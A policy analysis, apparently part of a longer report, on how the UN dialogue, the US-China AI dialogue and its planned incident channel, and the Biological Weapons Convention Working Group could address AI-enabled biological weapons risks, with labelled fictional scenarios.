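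The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's meeting place for governments and other groups, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The recurring themes it lists are unequal access to AI, technical capacity, human rights, the protection of children and cooperation between countries and other groups, but not biological weapons. Delegates could not have negotiated a technical rule in two days with thousands of people, but a smaller group could use later meetings to present its drafts to countries outside the group.

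### The criticism that Western institutions lead the field

Many of the institutions that define this subject are in the United States or Britain. NTI and Brookings are in Washington, CNAS helps run the INHR dialogue, and the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute hosted the London meeting of IDAIS. The Berggruen Institute, which helped fund the Brookings talks, is American, and Minderoo is Australian. Founders Pledge, a charity that began in London, funded the INHR work. *Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity* (Namdeo and Zhang, 2024) describes the wider debate on biosecurity as Western-dominated. Suryesh Namdeo is also a member of NTI's Forum, so he writes from experience.

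The criticism also applies to who pays for a meeting and who writes its first draft, because those people influence which dangers seem important. Namdeo and Zhang describe a 2022 meeting on releasing engineered organisms into the environment, where participants recognised that they had to assess the risk of not using the technology as well as the risk of using it. Security specialists from rich countries may concentrate on terrorists using chatbots, while a health official from a country short of vaccines may think more about a useful model that her scientists can't obtain. Even the IDAIS statement, which urges investment in regions with poor biosecurity, describes those regions as "shared vulnerabilities" and gives them no part in deciding what to do.

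Membership has widened. NTI's Forum includes African, Arab and Asian experts, and Chinese institutions help lead the Brookings and IDAIS dialogues. But Chinese participation mostly balances the two AI powers against each other, and does little for countries that rely on models from both. Readers also can't tell from a membership list who chose the questions.

Another reply is that expertise and companies are concentrated in a few countries, so any serious group will include many people from them. This justifies inviting many Americans and Europeans, but not letting them choose everyone else. People elsewhere also know more than this reply implies. Scientists in Nigeria published Africa's first genome of the COVID-19 virus in March 2020, within days of the country's first case. Leading roles can also be concentrated in one person. Bengio, who is Canadian, helped found IDAIS, chairs the International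 AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He is exceptionally well qualified, but a government that distrusted one of these bodies would have reason to doubt all three.

The UN offers a partial answer by giving every country a place. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, describes the choice of co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia as an attempt to move the centre of discussion away from the usual Western countries. But wide membership has not yet produced much detail on biology, and the detailed proposals still come from smaller groups with Western funding. Some governments may also use the complaint about representation to delay rules they dislike for other reasons. Organisers could more easily expose that tactic if the complaint were no longer true.

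The practical remedies are fairly cheap. A dialogue could disclose its funders, pay for travel and staff time, and translate drafts before the meeting. It could let African, Latin American and Southeast Asian members choose part of the agenda and write the first draft of at least one paper. Access to biological AI models would be a good first topic, because those members know best which conditions their own laboratories could meet.

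## Using the dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China already have an official dialogue on AI, and raising biological risks there would be quickest for the two governments. But the reported terms of their agreements do not mention biology, and neither government has explained how the planned AI incident channel would work. The table separates what the two governments agreed on from what only one of them announced.

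| Meeting or speech | What they agreed | What one side announced | Was biology named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Complaints about each other's conduct | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To resume talks on AI risks | Little detail | Not in the reported terms |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel and a next round in November | A shared term, "super intelligence" (United States) | Only by Bessent, as a possible topic |
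| Bessent's speech, 10 November | Nothing new | An exchange of methods for testing models (United States) | Not in reports of the speech |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | To cooperate more on AI, in general terms | "Minimum guardrails" and human control of military AI (United States) | Not in the reported terms |

### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government then published its own account. The White House described an exchange about AI safety and said American officials had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The two governments set no date for a second meeting, and none took place under President Biden. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed on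 human control of nuclear weapons, but they did so outside these talks.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and began a tariff war in which duties reached 145%, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). The two countries agreed to a truce that October. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks on AI. But they had rebuilt the relationship largely around trade, and trade officials took charge of the AI talks too.

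### The September agreement

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism they use for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session took place in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American side, according to Chinese state television (央视新闻, *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Both men have direct access to their presidents and already meet regularly. But neither is responsible for public health or biological arms control, and a dispute over tariffs could delay a meeting about safety.

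Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists two results on AI: a dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described much the same results in its own announcement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI and that American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met.

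The clearest official reference to biology is still Bessent's remark about non-state actors, which came from one government and described a possibility. The Straits Times' preview of the November talks included bioweapons in a list of shared dangers, but that list came from the news agency AFP, not from either government. An American proposal to discuss biology would fit the agreed phrase "risks and benefits", but Chinese officials have not said they would accept one.

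China also sees limits to what the dialogue should do. On 28 September a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo said China was willing to continue the exchanges but supported the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese negotiators may therefore accept a bilateral warning system more readily than bilateral rules that other countries would have to follow.

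### "AI" or "super intelligence"

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House also said Trump and Xi had agreed to use that term. Xinhua's report of the summit refers only to AI and records no agreement on a name. Guo used only "AI" two days later, as did the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting in November.

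The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The difference could matter for biology if the term appears in a binding agreement. Under the researchers' definition, an agreement on superintelligence would leave out today's chatbots. It would also leave out biological AI models, which may be excellent at designing proteins but unable to do anything else. Negotiators could avoid the problem by letting each side keep its own name for the dialogue and adding an annex that lists the covered systems by capability.

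### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Biological tests are a standard part of that work at the leading American companies, so such an exchange is probably the easiest way to bring biology into the dialogue. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, and the September terms had not mentioned testing.

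Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, as reported in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI and to keep the technology under human control at all times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

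American officials then made larger claims in interviews. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person's involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of human control but named no limits on military systems. The two accounts are compatible. Bessent's is much more specific, but it leaves open whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

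The evidence for the reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is even weaker. The phrase comes from an NBC interview in which Trump also said that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" the next day, and that he told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Yet during the same trip he promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The reported Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Until an official text appears, diplomats should cite the phrase as Trump's description of a conversation, not as a commitment by two states.

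The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session by 3 December. The officials may have postponed it or met quietly, and it would be unwise to base a proposal on either guess.

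### The declaration with Russia and the G20

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint statement. Its four numbered points cover UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum, limits on international courts, and nuclear weapons. The statement contains nothing on biological weapons or AI.

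In the fourth point, the three governments promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of "nuclear weapons". The usual wider phrase, "weapons of mass destruction", would have included biological weapons. Its absence doesn't show that anyone proposed it and was refused, since the leaders wrote a short text after about 90 minutes of talks. But all three states belong to the BWC, so reaffirming its ban would have committed them to nothing new. The dialogue could take up biological weapons later, but only if all three governments agreed.

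Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On 25 November, Africanews linked the planned meeting to new American tariff plans, and no published agenda appears to mention AI or biology. Military contacts are more regular. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials talked for two days about crisis communications in Washington in early November, and that a maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree among themselves. Similar disagreements could slow the AI incident channel, since more departments have an interest in it.

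### What counts as an AI incident

A biological plot could easily fall outside the channel's definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an incident, such as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who is at each end of the line, The Straits Times reported. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), calls for the two governments to agree on grades of risk and then on which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what should follow if one side fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, but the commentary is not an official agenda, and it mostly concerns models that escape or go out of control.

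The definition should include serious misuse by people, whether or not the model behaved as its developer intended. A model that helped a terrorist plan an attack would have done what its user asked, without escaping or going out of control. If the definition covered only malfunctions, a duty officer who received a report of a biological plot could correctly decide that it doesn't belong on the channel.

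The governments also need a threshold for deciding which cases to report to each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies refer 300 worrying cases a year to officials, and three are real plots. If Washington passed on all 300, it would report every plot, but 99% of its warnings would be false and Beijing would soon stop treating them as urgent. If it passed on only the 20 most serious cases and two were real, one warning in ten would be right, but one plot would go unreported. There is no correct threshold, but each government should know which one the other is using. Otherwise, neither could tell whether the other's silence meant that nothing had happened or that a case had been judged not serious enough to report.

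### Who answers, how fast, and with what information

Bessent and He can't staff a telephone at night, so the channel needs an office in each capital that is always open, with a duty officer who can contact police, health officials and a biologist without asking permission first. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach officials who could discuss it. Military lines would be a poor substitute in a case of civilian misuse, because a warning about disease sent through a defence ministry would look like an accusation regardless of its wording.

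How quickly the two governments should warn each other depends on the danger. An AI agent that has broken into a power company's network can do harm within minutes, but a group planning a biological attack still has to do physical work that normally takes much longer. The International Health Regulations, the main global rules on reporting outbreaks, give a country 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 hours to report it. An AI incident channel could be quicker because governments could send the first message without proof. A reasonable rule would be for one government to send a notice within 12 hours of judging a threat credible, for the other to acknowledge it within one hour, and for updates to follow every day even if nothing has changed.

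The notice should give the general kind of harm feared, the suspected location, the model involved, what the developer has done and how confident the sender is. It should leave out the model's answers and the users' exact questions, which are information hazards and would seldom help the police find anyone. Whether to include names and account records is harder to decide. Police may need them, but a government could misuse the channel to identify critics who use foreign AI services. The sender could release them only to a named police contact, for that case, after officials have checked that the threat is biological and not political.

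The developer of an open-weight model may have no records to share, so the first evidence would probably come from police or an informant. A channel designed around company reports would miss these cases.

### Telling a warning from an accusation

An incident can frighten one government even if the other did not plan it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, finds it unclear how one government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. An outbreak would be worse, because investigators may need weeks to establish whether it was natural and longer to find out who caused it.

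Careful wording can help. A warning could read: "An American company has reported users who may be planning to spread disease. Their connection appears to come from your territory. We have moderate confidence in the location and no evidence that any official is involved. Please confirm receipt and name a police contact." Here the sender separates location from responsibility and requests only what the duty officer can provide. If the sender instead used the same evidence to write "A Chinese group is using AI to build a biological weapon, and your government must explain itself," they would be demanding an answer from people who may know nothing.

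The two governments could agree on such a form in advance and include a sentence stating that a notice is not a complaint under the BWC. They could also agree to make no public statement for a fixed period unless people are in immediate danger. Regular test messages would also help. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, opened in 1963, test it every hour, so they know it works and are used to hearing from each other. None of this would stop a government from sending a false warning to embarrass its rival, but a record of specific, checkable notices would make a dishonest one easier to recognise.

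### The Munich exercise

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants work through an invented crisis. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes the scenario as a pandemic of an enterovirus that an extremist group had engineered with the help of AI. In the scenario, the pandemic caused more than 850 million cases, about one for every ten people in the world, and 60 million deaths, roughly 7% of cases. NTI's summary describes the participants as senior leaders but does not list their governments or organisations.

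O'Prey and Teran report six findings. They judge the scenario plausible enough to justify action soon, and say that AI is lowering barriers to biological weapons while raising the possible harm. They find that existing security arrangements are unprepared, but that governments or companies could intervene at several points. They want developers to lead on technical safeguards, and they warn against needless limits on beneficial science. The finding most relevant to diplomats is that governments have no official international forum in which to assess these risks together and coordinate a response. The US–China dialogue could fill part of this gap, but it would leave out every country that the fictional virus reached after the first two.

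Their four recommendations are research on safeguards, national institutes for AI safety and security, a global platform for sharing good practice, and wider use of AI in preparing for pandemics. These are mostly long-term measures and would do little to help an official who had just learned of a plot.

This kind of exercise can't establish how likely the attack is, though it can reveal that nobody knows whom to call. The organisers decided beforehand that AI would help and that the virus would spread, so the exercise didn't test whether the extremists would fail in the laboratory. The finding that the scenario is plausible rests on the judgement of technical and counter-terrorism experts. The exercise also predates the trials of uplift described earlier. NTI campaigns for stronger biosecurity, so a government that disagreed with it could say that the scenario led to the recommendations the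 organisers already favoured.

Publicising an exercise can also feed conspiracy theories. In 2021 the same two organisations ran an exercise about an engineered monkeypox virus. When a real outbreak of the disease, now called mpox, spread the next year, people online cited the exercise as evidence that the outbreak was planned. If American and Chinese officials rehearse a biological crisis together, they should decide beforehand what they will publish about it.

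### A fictional case

The following case is invented. It begins before anyone is ill, when a warning could do the most good. Software at an American AI company flags two accounts on a Friday afternoon in December, when it is already Saturday morning in Beijing.

| Hour | Washington | Beijing | What happens | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fri 2 pm | Sat 3 am | The software flags questions that suggest a plan to spread disease, and an employee starts reading | The case joins a queue and nobody reads it until Monday |
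| 4 | Fri 6 pm | Sat 7 am | A company biologist finds the plan credible; the company suspends the accounts, saves the records and calls the government | The suspension alerts the users, or the company calls an office that has closed |
| 10 | Sat midnight | Sat 1 pm | Police, health and intelligence officials agree that the threat is credible; the connection points to a city in eastern China | Intelligence officials want to keep watching, or lawyers disagree about sharing customer data |
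| 12 | Sat 2 am | Sat 3 pm | Washington sends a first notice | Officials wait for certainty, or write an accusation |
| 13 | Sat 3 am | Sat 4 pm | The duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt and calls the police | The officer has no authority to contact another ministry |
| 20 | Sat 10 am | Sat 11 pm | Beijing asks for the full conversations; Washington sends connection records only | Each side suspects the other of hiding something or seeking secrets |
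| 30 | Sat 8 pm | Sun 9 am | Chinese police find a rented server and no suspects; the users had connected through it from a third country | Beijing decides that the warning was false and stops cooperating |
| 34 | Sun midnight | Sun 1 pm | Both governments warn the third country | It has no place on the channel, and nobody knows whom to call |
| 40 | Sun 6 am | Sun 7 pm | A newspaper reports a "Chinese bioweapon plot", and both governments issue a correction they have agreed | A politician repeats the headline first |
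| 60 | Mon 2 am | Mon 3 pm | Police in the third country arrest two people and find no dangerous material | They miss material that has already left the building |

Twelve hours pass before Washington sends the message, which then takes one hour to reach Beijing and get an answer. A faster line between the capitals would save almost no time. Each government could save more by telling its AI companies which office to call and by deciding in advance who may approve a notice. The United States could do both without China's agreement.

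The evidence about location was real but misleading. If Washington had accused a Chinese group at hour 12, it would have been proved wrong by hour 30, and Beijing would have had little reason to help find the actual plotters. The careful notice was still correct, because its only claim was that the connection appeared to come from China. Beijing also had to tell Washington about the server, which meant revealing something about its own investigation. Chinese officials would be more willing to do this if earlier notices had been accurate and stayed out of the newspapers.

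The suspects were in the third country, which heard about them 22 hours after Beijing did. The two governments could shorten this delay by keeping a list of contacts in other countries and agreeing that either may warn a country where people could be in danger. Requiring joint approval would let either government block a warning that could protect people elsewhere.

The case becomes harder if the group used an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. No company software would flag the users, and the case might be discovered only months later, when police in the third country examine a seized computer. American officials might then want to discuss why the developer released the model, while Chinese officials would want to know whether the police had evidence that the model had helped the group at all. Both questions are reasonable, but neither belongs in the first notice, because the urgent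 task would be to find out whether the group had made anything and whether anyone else was working with it.

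## Working through the Biological Weapons Convention

The planned AI incident channel would connect only Washington and Beijing, so a third country drawn into a biological plot would have to raise it elsewhere, such as in the BWC, where every state party can take part. Diplomats in the BWC Working Group have been negotiating a package since 2023 that includes a permanent mechanism for scientific advice, which could examine AI's implications for biological weapons. They had agreed on most of the text by August 2026, but a single state can still block the rest under the consensus rule.

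### What the Working Group can decide

States parties set up the BWC Working Group in 2022 at the Ninth Review Conference. They make their main decisions at these conferences, which take place about every five years. The group's mandate, reprinted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven topics: cooperation under Article X, scientific and technological developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for a country attacked with biological weapons, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The mandate also requires the group to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one for Article X cooperation and one for scientific advice.

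The mandate does not mention AI, though the topic of scientific developments is broad enough to include it. The general recommendations on science in the October 2025 draft refer to "emerging and converging technologies". They encourage governments to share what they learn about risks and benefits, and to develop measures against misuse that suit their national circumstances. A government could follow all of these recommendations without requiring any company to test an AI model, so the science mechanism is the most important part of the draft for AI.

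The group can only make recommendations, so success in December would not create either mechanism. Its report goes to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, or to an earlier special conference if states parties request one, and delegates there decide what to do with it.

### Yellow, green and uncoloured text

Ambassador Meyer, who chairs the group, uses colours to show how far each paragraph has progressed. Delegates have agreed to yellow text in informal consultations, and to green text in a formal meeting as well. Text without colour is still open, and square brackets mark wording that some delegations have proposed and others have not accepted.

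Much of the bargaining takes place in small private groups, where delegates can try out a compromise without having to defend it on a webcast. In August 2026 there were five active groups, covering sanctions (led by India and Norway), confidence-building (Peru), verification (the Netherlands), a cooperation fund (Canada and South Africa) and science (Pakistan). Splitting the work this way saves time but is hard on small delegations, some of which have only one person available. On the last afternoon, Australia asked for time to study a compromise from Peru's group because its delegates had been in other rooms, but it accepted the text before the meeting ended.

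Even green text is provisional. Delegates approve each paragraph on the assumption that they will later approve the whole report, and if they don't, no government is bound by what it accepted earlier. Yellow text is less secure. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs that delegates had already accepted in private. Meyer asked them why they had sent people to the informal consultations, CBW Events reported.

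### From page 9 to 93.5%

States parties had hoped to finish by the end of 2025. But that December, delegates got only to about page 9 of a 29-page draft in three days of reading, according to CBW Events' *'Slow, slow, park, park, slow'* (2025). At that pace, one reading would have taken nearly ten days, but the session lasted five. It ended without a final report, so Meyer called an extra session for February 2026 and shortened the August one to offset the added days.

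The pace then improved. The share of the text in yellow or green rose from roughly 60% to 75% during the February session, as CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) records. By the end of the August session it was 93.5%. Meyer told the closing meeting that the figure was 98.2% if he included text in brackets, according to an unofficial automatic transcript from the United Nations. The lower figure is the better guide because brackets mark disagreement.

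Even the 93.5% figure may make the negotiation look closer to finished than it is, because it is based on word count rather than difficulty. A paragraph on where a committee meets can count as much as one on whether a single government can stop the committee's work. Meyer said in February that most of what remained required political choices, not further clarification.

The final session in December will have two three-hour meetings a day for five days, or about 30 hours of formal meetings, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention tenth session*. As of 4 December, the session has not begun, and there is no public account of whether the autumn consultations settled any of the open disputes.

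### The proposed science mechanism

Some governments originally wanted a small board of experts, while others wanted a body open to every state party. By 2024, most governments that expressed a preference accepted a combination of the two. The table shows the design as of August 2026.

| Part | Members | Work | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | All states parties | Meets for four days a year, discusses scientific topics and reports annually to states parties | Whether it must act by consensus |
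| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts who serve as individuals | Meets twice a year and online, and writes reports | How to balance regions and sexes |
| Temporary working groups | Specialists in one topic | Study that topic for a fixed period | Who may create them, and who pays |

Governments would nominate candidates for the Reporting Committee. Under a plan that gained support in February, the chair of the mechanism would consult states parties and draw up a list, which the Review Conference would adopt as a package. Delegates could not reject individual names, but a government that strongly opposed one expert might hold up all 25. Guthrie points out a practical flaw in CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026): the chair must compile the list before the conference, but the mechanism does not exist until the conference creates it.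 He thinks the first round will probably need a one-off arrangement.

Delegates also argued about whether experts should declare conflicts of interest. Canada said such declarations are routine in science. Russia replied that it has no such practice, that a government vouches for the people it nominates, and that rivals could use unfounded accusations to obstruct an expert's work, according to a UN transcript of the meeting. Meyer asked what would happen to an expert who lied. India suggested voluntary declarations, which Panama thought would undermine the mechanism.

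Declarations would matter a great deal for AI, because many of the people who know most about AI and biology work for AI companies or receive money from them. Excluding these experts would leave the committee short of knowledge. The American delegate made a similar point about experts in general, arguing that a declaration should let governments judge advice in context and need not disqualify anyone.

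### How a question about AI would reach a decision

Suppose that in September 2028 a developer releases an open-weight biological AI model that is much better than earlier ones at designing viruses. Kenya then asks whether states parties should update the national laws they maintain under the treaty. This hypothetical case assumes that the Review Group meets every August and the Meeting of States Parties every December.

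| Step | Faster route | Slower route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the study | November 2028: the chair proposes a temporary working group and no state objects | August 2029: after an objection in November, the Review Group approves the topic at its next meeting |
| Experts' report | August 2029 | August 2030 |
| Report to states parties | December 2029 | December 2030 |
| Decision | December 2029, if annual meetings may take one | 2032, at the Eleventh Review Conference |
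| Time since the model's release | 15 months | About four years |

The faster route depends on two points that delegates have not settled. The first step uses a written "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a government objects by a deadline. Some states want only review conferences to be able to create temporary working groups, as CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, and others fear that waiting up to five years for a conference would keep the mechanism from responding to events. The last step requires that annual meetings can make decisions. Even then, the result would probably be a shared understanding or a recommendation, and each government would still have to change its own law.

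### Whether it could keep pace with AI

The mechanism could not keep up with individual models, so a report on what one model can do would be out of date by the time delegates read it. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months. Even on the faster route, a developer might release three new versions before states parties decided anything.

Experts could give better advice on questions whose answers change more slowly, such as what evidence a government should ask a developer for, which kinds of biological data need protection, or whether an AI model that operates laboratory equipment requires new safety rules. They could use test results from institutes that already examine models, so they would not have to run tests themselves. The International Science Council (2025) wants the advisory body to monitor science continuously and anticipate developments, which suits AI better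 than occasional studies.

The experts' usefulness will depend partly on how they report. Some delegations want them to reach consensus. If they had to agree on every sentence, one expert could remove an unwelcome finding, and the others might have to negotiate over wording for months. Many of the delegations that favour consensus would accept a report that sets out the experts' differing views. Such a report on AI would be quicker to produce and more honest, since specialists disagree about how much current models could help someone develop a biological weapon.

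Governments also have to ask sensible questions. Guthrie warns that how officials pose a question can strongly influence the advice they get, and that they may not know enough to pose it well. If delegates asked whether AI can make a biological weapon, a truthful expert would have to say no, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work. They would learn more by asking which obstacles AI has already made easier to overcome. Few of the diplomats now in Geneva seem prepared for this. Organisations worked hard before the 2022 conference to teach delegates how scientific advice works, but Guthrie estimates that only a handful of the people at the February session had taken part.

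The October 2025 draft would expand the Implementation Support Unit from four people to seven, who would have to run both mechanisms along with several new databases and training programmes. The fourth of the current posts lasts only until 2027 unless states parties renew it. With so few staff, a mechanism could give governments a common account of AI every year, which they lack today, but it could not warn them about a dangerous model in the week of its release.

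### Why scientific advice is tied to cooperation

Many developing countries will not accept the science mechanism unless they also get the cooperation mechanism. They suspect that a body studying dangerous technology will mostly produce reasons to restrict it, and they want a matching body that helps them obtain technology for peaceful use. In August, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other.

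Under Article X, developing states want training, laboratory equipment and help with detecting diseases, and they want exporting countries to stop refusing sales that have a peaceful purpose. Past review conferences gave them some support. They urged states with advanced biotechnology to promote its transfer "on an equal and non-discriminatory basis", and said that governments should not use the treaty's ban on helping others to acquire weapons to limit peaceful transfers. The same conferences called for effective export controls, so both sides can quote earlier agreements.

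The October 2025 draft would create a fund for projects that states parties propose. A Steering Group of 20 governments would choose among the proposals, and the full membership would then approve its choices as a single package. Contributions would be voluntary. Recipients would be encouraged to pay 10% of a project's cost, or 5% if they are among the least developed countries or small island states.

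One of the fund's purposes is to help countries benefit fully from scientific advances relevant to the treaty. This could plausibly cover training and computing power for scientists who want to use biological AI models, although delegates would have to agree that it does. Such a project would make tiered access easier for poorer countries to accept and give their governments a reason to support work on AI risks. However, the fund would need money to do this, and the draft does not guarantee any.

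Linking the mechanisms means a dispute over export licences can delay scientific advice that almost everyone wants. But separating them would probably fail. If states parties adopted the science mechanism first, developing countries would lose their best means of getting the other one, so any of them could refuse to agree.

### Who disagrees with whom

| Dispute | Positions in 2026 | At the end of the August session |
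|---|---|---|
| Consensus in the new bodies | Russia insisted on it; Germany wanted the words "by consensus" left in brackets | Open |
| Role of annual meetings | The United States, Britain, France, Germany and South Korea wanted annual science reports to go to these meetings; Russia, Cuba and Iran objected | Annual reports to states parties agreed; power to take decisions open |
| Geographical representation | Niger proposed a firm requirement, with support from Algeria, Cuba, Panama, South Africa, Thailand and others; the United States wanted no such wording | Open |
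| Sanctions and transfer limits | The United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side; Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other | Partly agreed |
| Cooperation fund | The United States opposed donors that are not states parties; the Netherlands and all others who spoke wanted a wider pool | Open |
| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | The United States wanted to delete the mention; China wanted states parties at least to "acknowledge" them | No settlement reported |

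The dispute over annual meetings is about who can act between review conferences. Russia argued that Article XII of the treaty gives the review of new science to those conferences. Britain answered that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the advice. Panama compared the two mechanisms and noted that nobody proposed waiting five years to approve a cooperation project. The next day, Pakistan's group found a compromise under which the Review Group reports to states parties every year and the conference receives a five-year compilation. This was progress on AI, but a yearly report is less useful if nobody can act on it until the next conference.

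Representation affects what the experts would know. Uganda's delegate said he would be shocked if people met to discuss outbreaks that affect his country and nobody from the region was there. Niger wanted wording that would require a balanced committee, because the existing phrase promised only an effort to achieve balance. Supporters of balance also disagree on wording. Spain insists on "gender balance", while Iran prefers "equal opportunities" for men and women.

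Sanctions and export limits have divided states parties for decades. Exporting countries want the final say over whether a sale could contribute to a weapon, and importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal. In August delegates agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions after the facilitators rewrote it to recall what earlier conferences had said. They then could not agree on whether the new cooperation body "may", "should" or "will" report on how states are carrying out Article X. The United States and Germany preferred "may", and Iran wanted "will". A stronger verb would give importing countries a regular occasion to complain about refusals, and they could use it to complain about access to American AI models too.

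Developing countries have already compromised on funding. India recalled that contributions to the fund were originally meant to be compulsory and were made voluntary to reach consensus. Donors outside the treaty, such as the EU, could make up part of the difference, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. The American delegation did not clearly explain its objection to outside donors, which Guthrie thinks may reflect a change in national policy. If the United States prevails, the fund's supporters, having already given up compulsory contributions, will also lose some of the most likely voluntary donors.

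### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines contain ten principles, under which scientists should consider how others could misuse their work, institutions should train their staff and oversee research, and those who publish results should weigh the benefits against the risks. The principles apply to scientists who design proteins with AI models as well as to those who work at a bench.

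In the October 2025 draft, states parties would "welcome" the guidelines as one useful model. By August 2026 the verb was "acknowledge", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026). Russia opposed the deletion. Iran suggested the still weaker "take note". China said that an earlier text had used "endorse" and that it would not go below "acknowledge".

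Guthrie reports no reason for the American request. Washington may not want to give China credit for a text named after a Chinese city, but that is a guess. Deleting the sentence would not change any scientist's duties, since the principles would remain voluntary and available to anyone. The loss would be political, because the guidelines are among the few detailed biosecurity texts that Chinese and American experts wrote together. If the two governments cannot agree to acknowledge them, they will find it harder to agree on new rules for AI.

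### How one objection stops a text

The argument over representation shows how a single delegation can block text under the consensus rule. On 18 August, ten delegations supported or accepted some version of the wording on regions or gender. Meyer then asked whether the United States could join the consensus. The American delegate said that, regrettably, it could not, so the text stayed in brackets and Meyer moved to the next paragraph.

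A delegation can also block text it doesn't object to. Russia refused to turn several paragraphs green, including one on a list of up to ten replacement experts, until other delegations accepted a separate paragraph of the draft. Its delegate called this a step-by-step approach. Meyer replied that Russia seemed to be the only delegation taking it.

Because a single objection can block a paragraph, agreement is hard to reach even when nearly everyone is cooperative. If 100 delegations each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a paragraph, it would pass only about 37% of the time. Real objections aren't independent, because delegations trade concessions and follow their allies, and most prefer not to be seen blocking an agreement alone. That is why over nine-tenths of the draft is now green or yellow. But trading concessions also gives each government a reason to withhold its consent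 until the last day.

The United States shares the blame with Russia and Iran, the two countries that Guthrie named before the August session as having raised objections at recent meetings. The United States was alone in its positions on representation and outside donors, and both it and Iran asked for more time to study a text on confidence-building.

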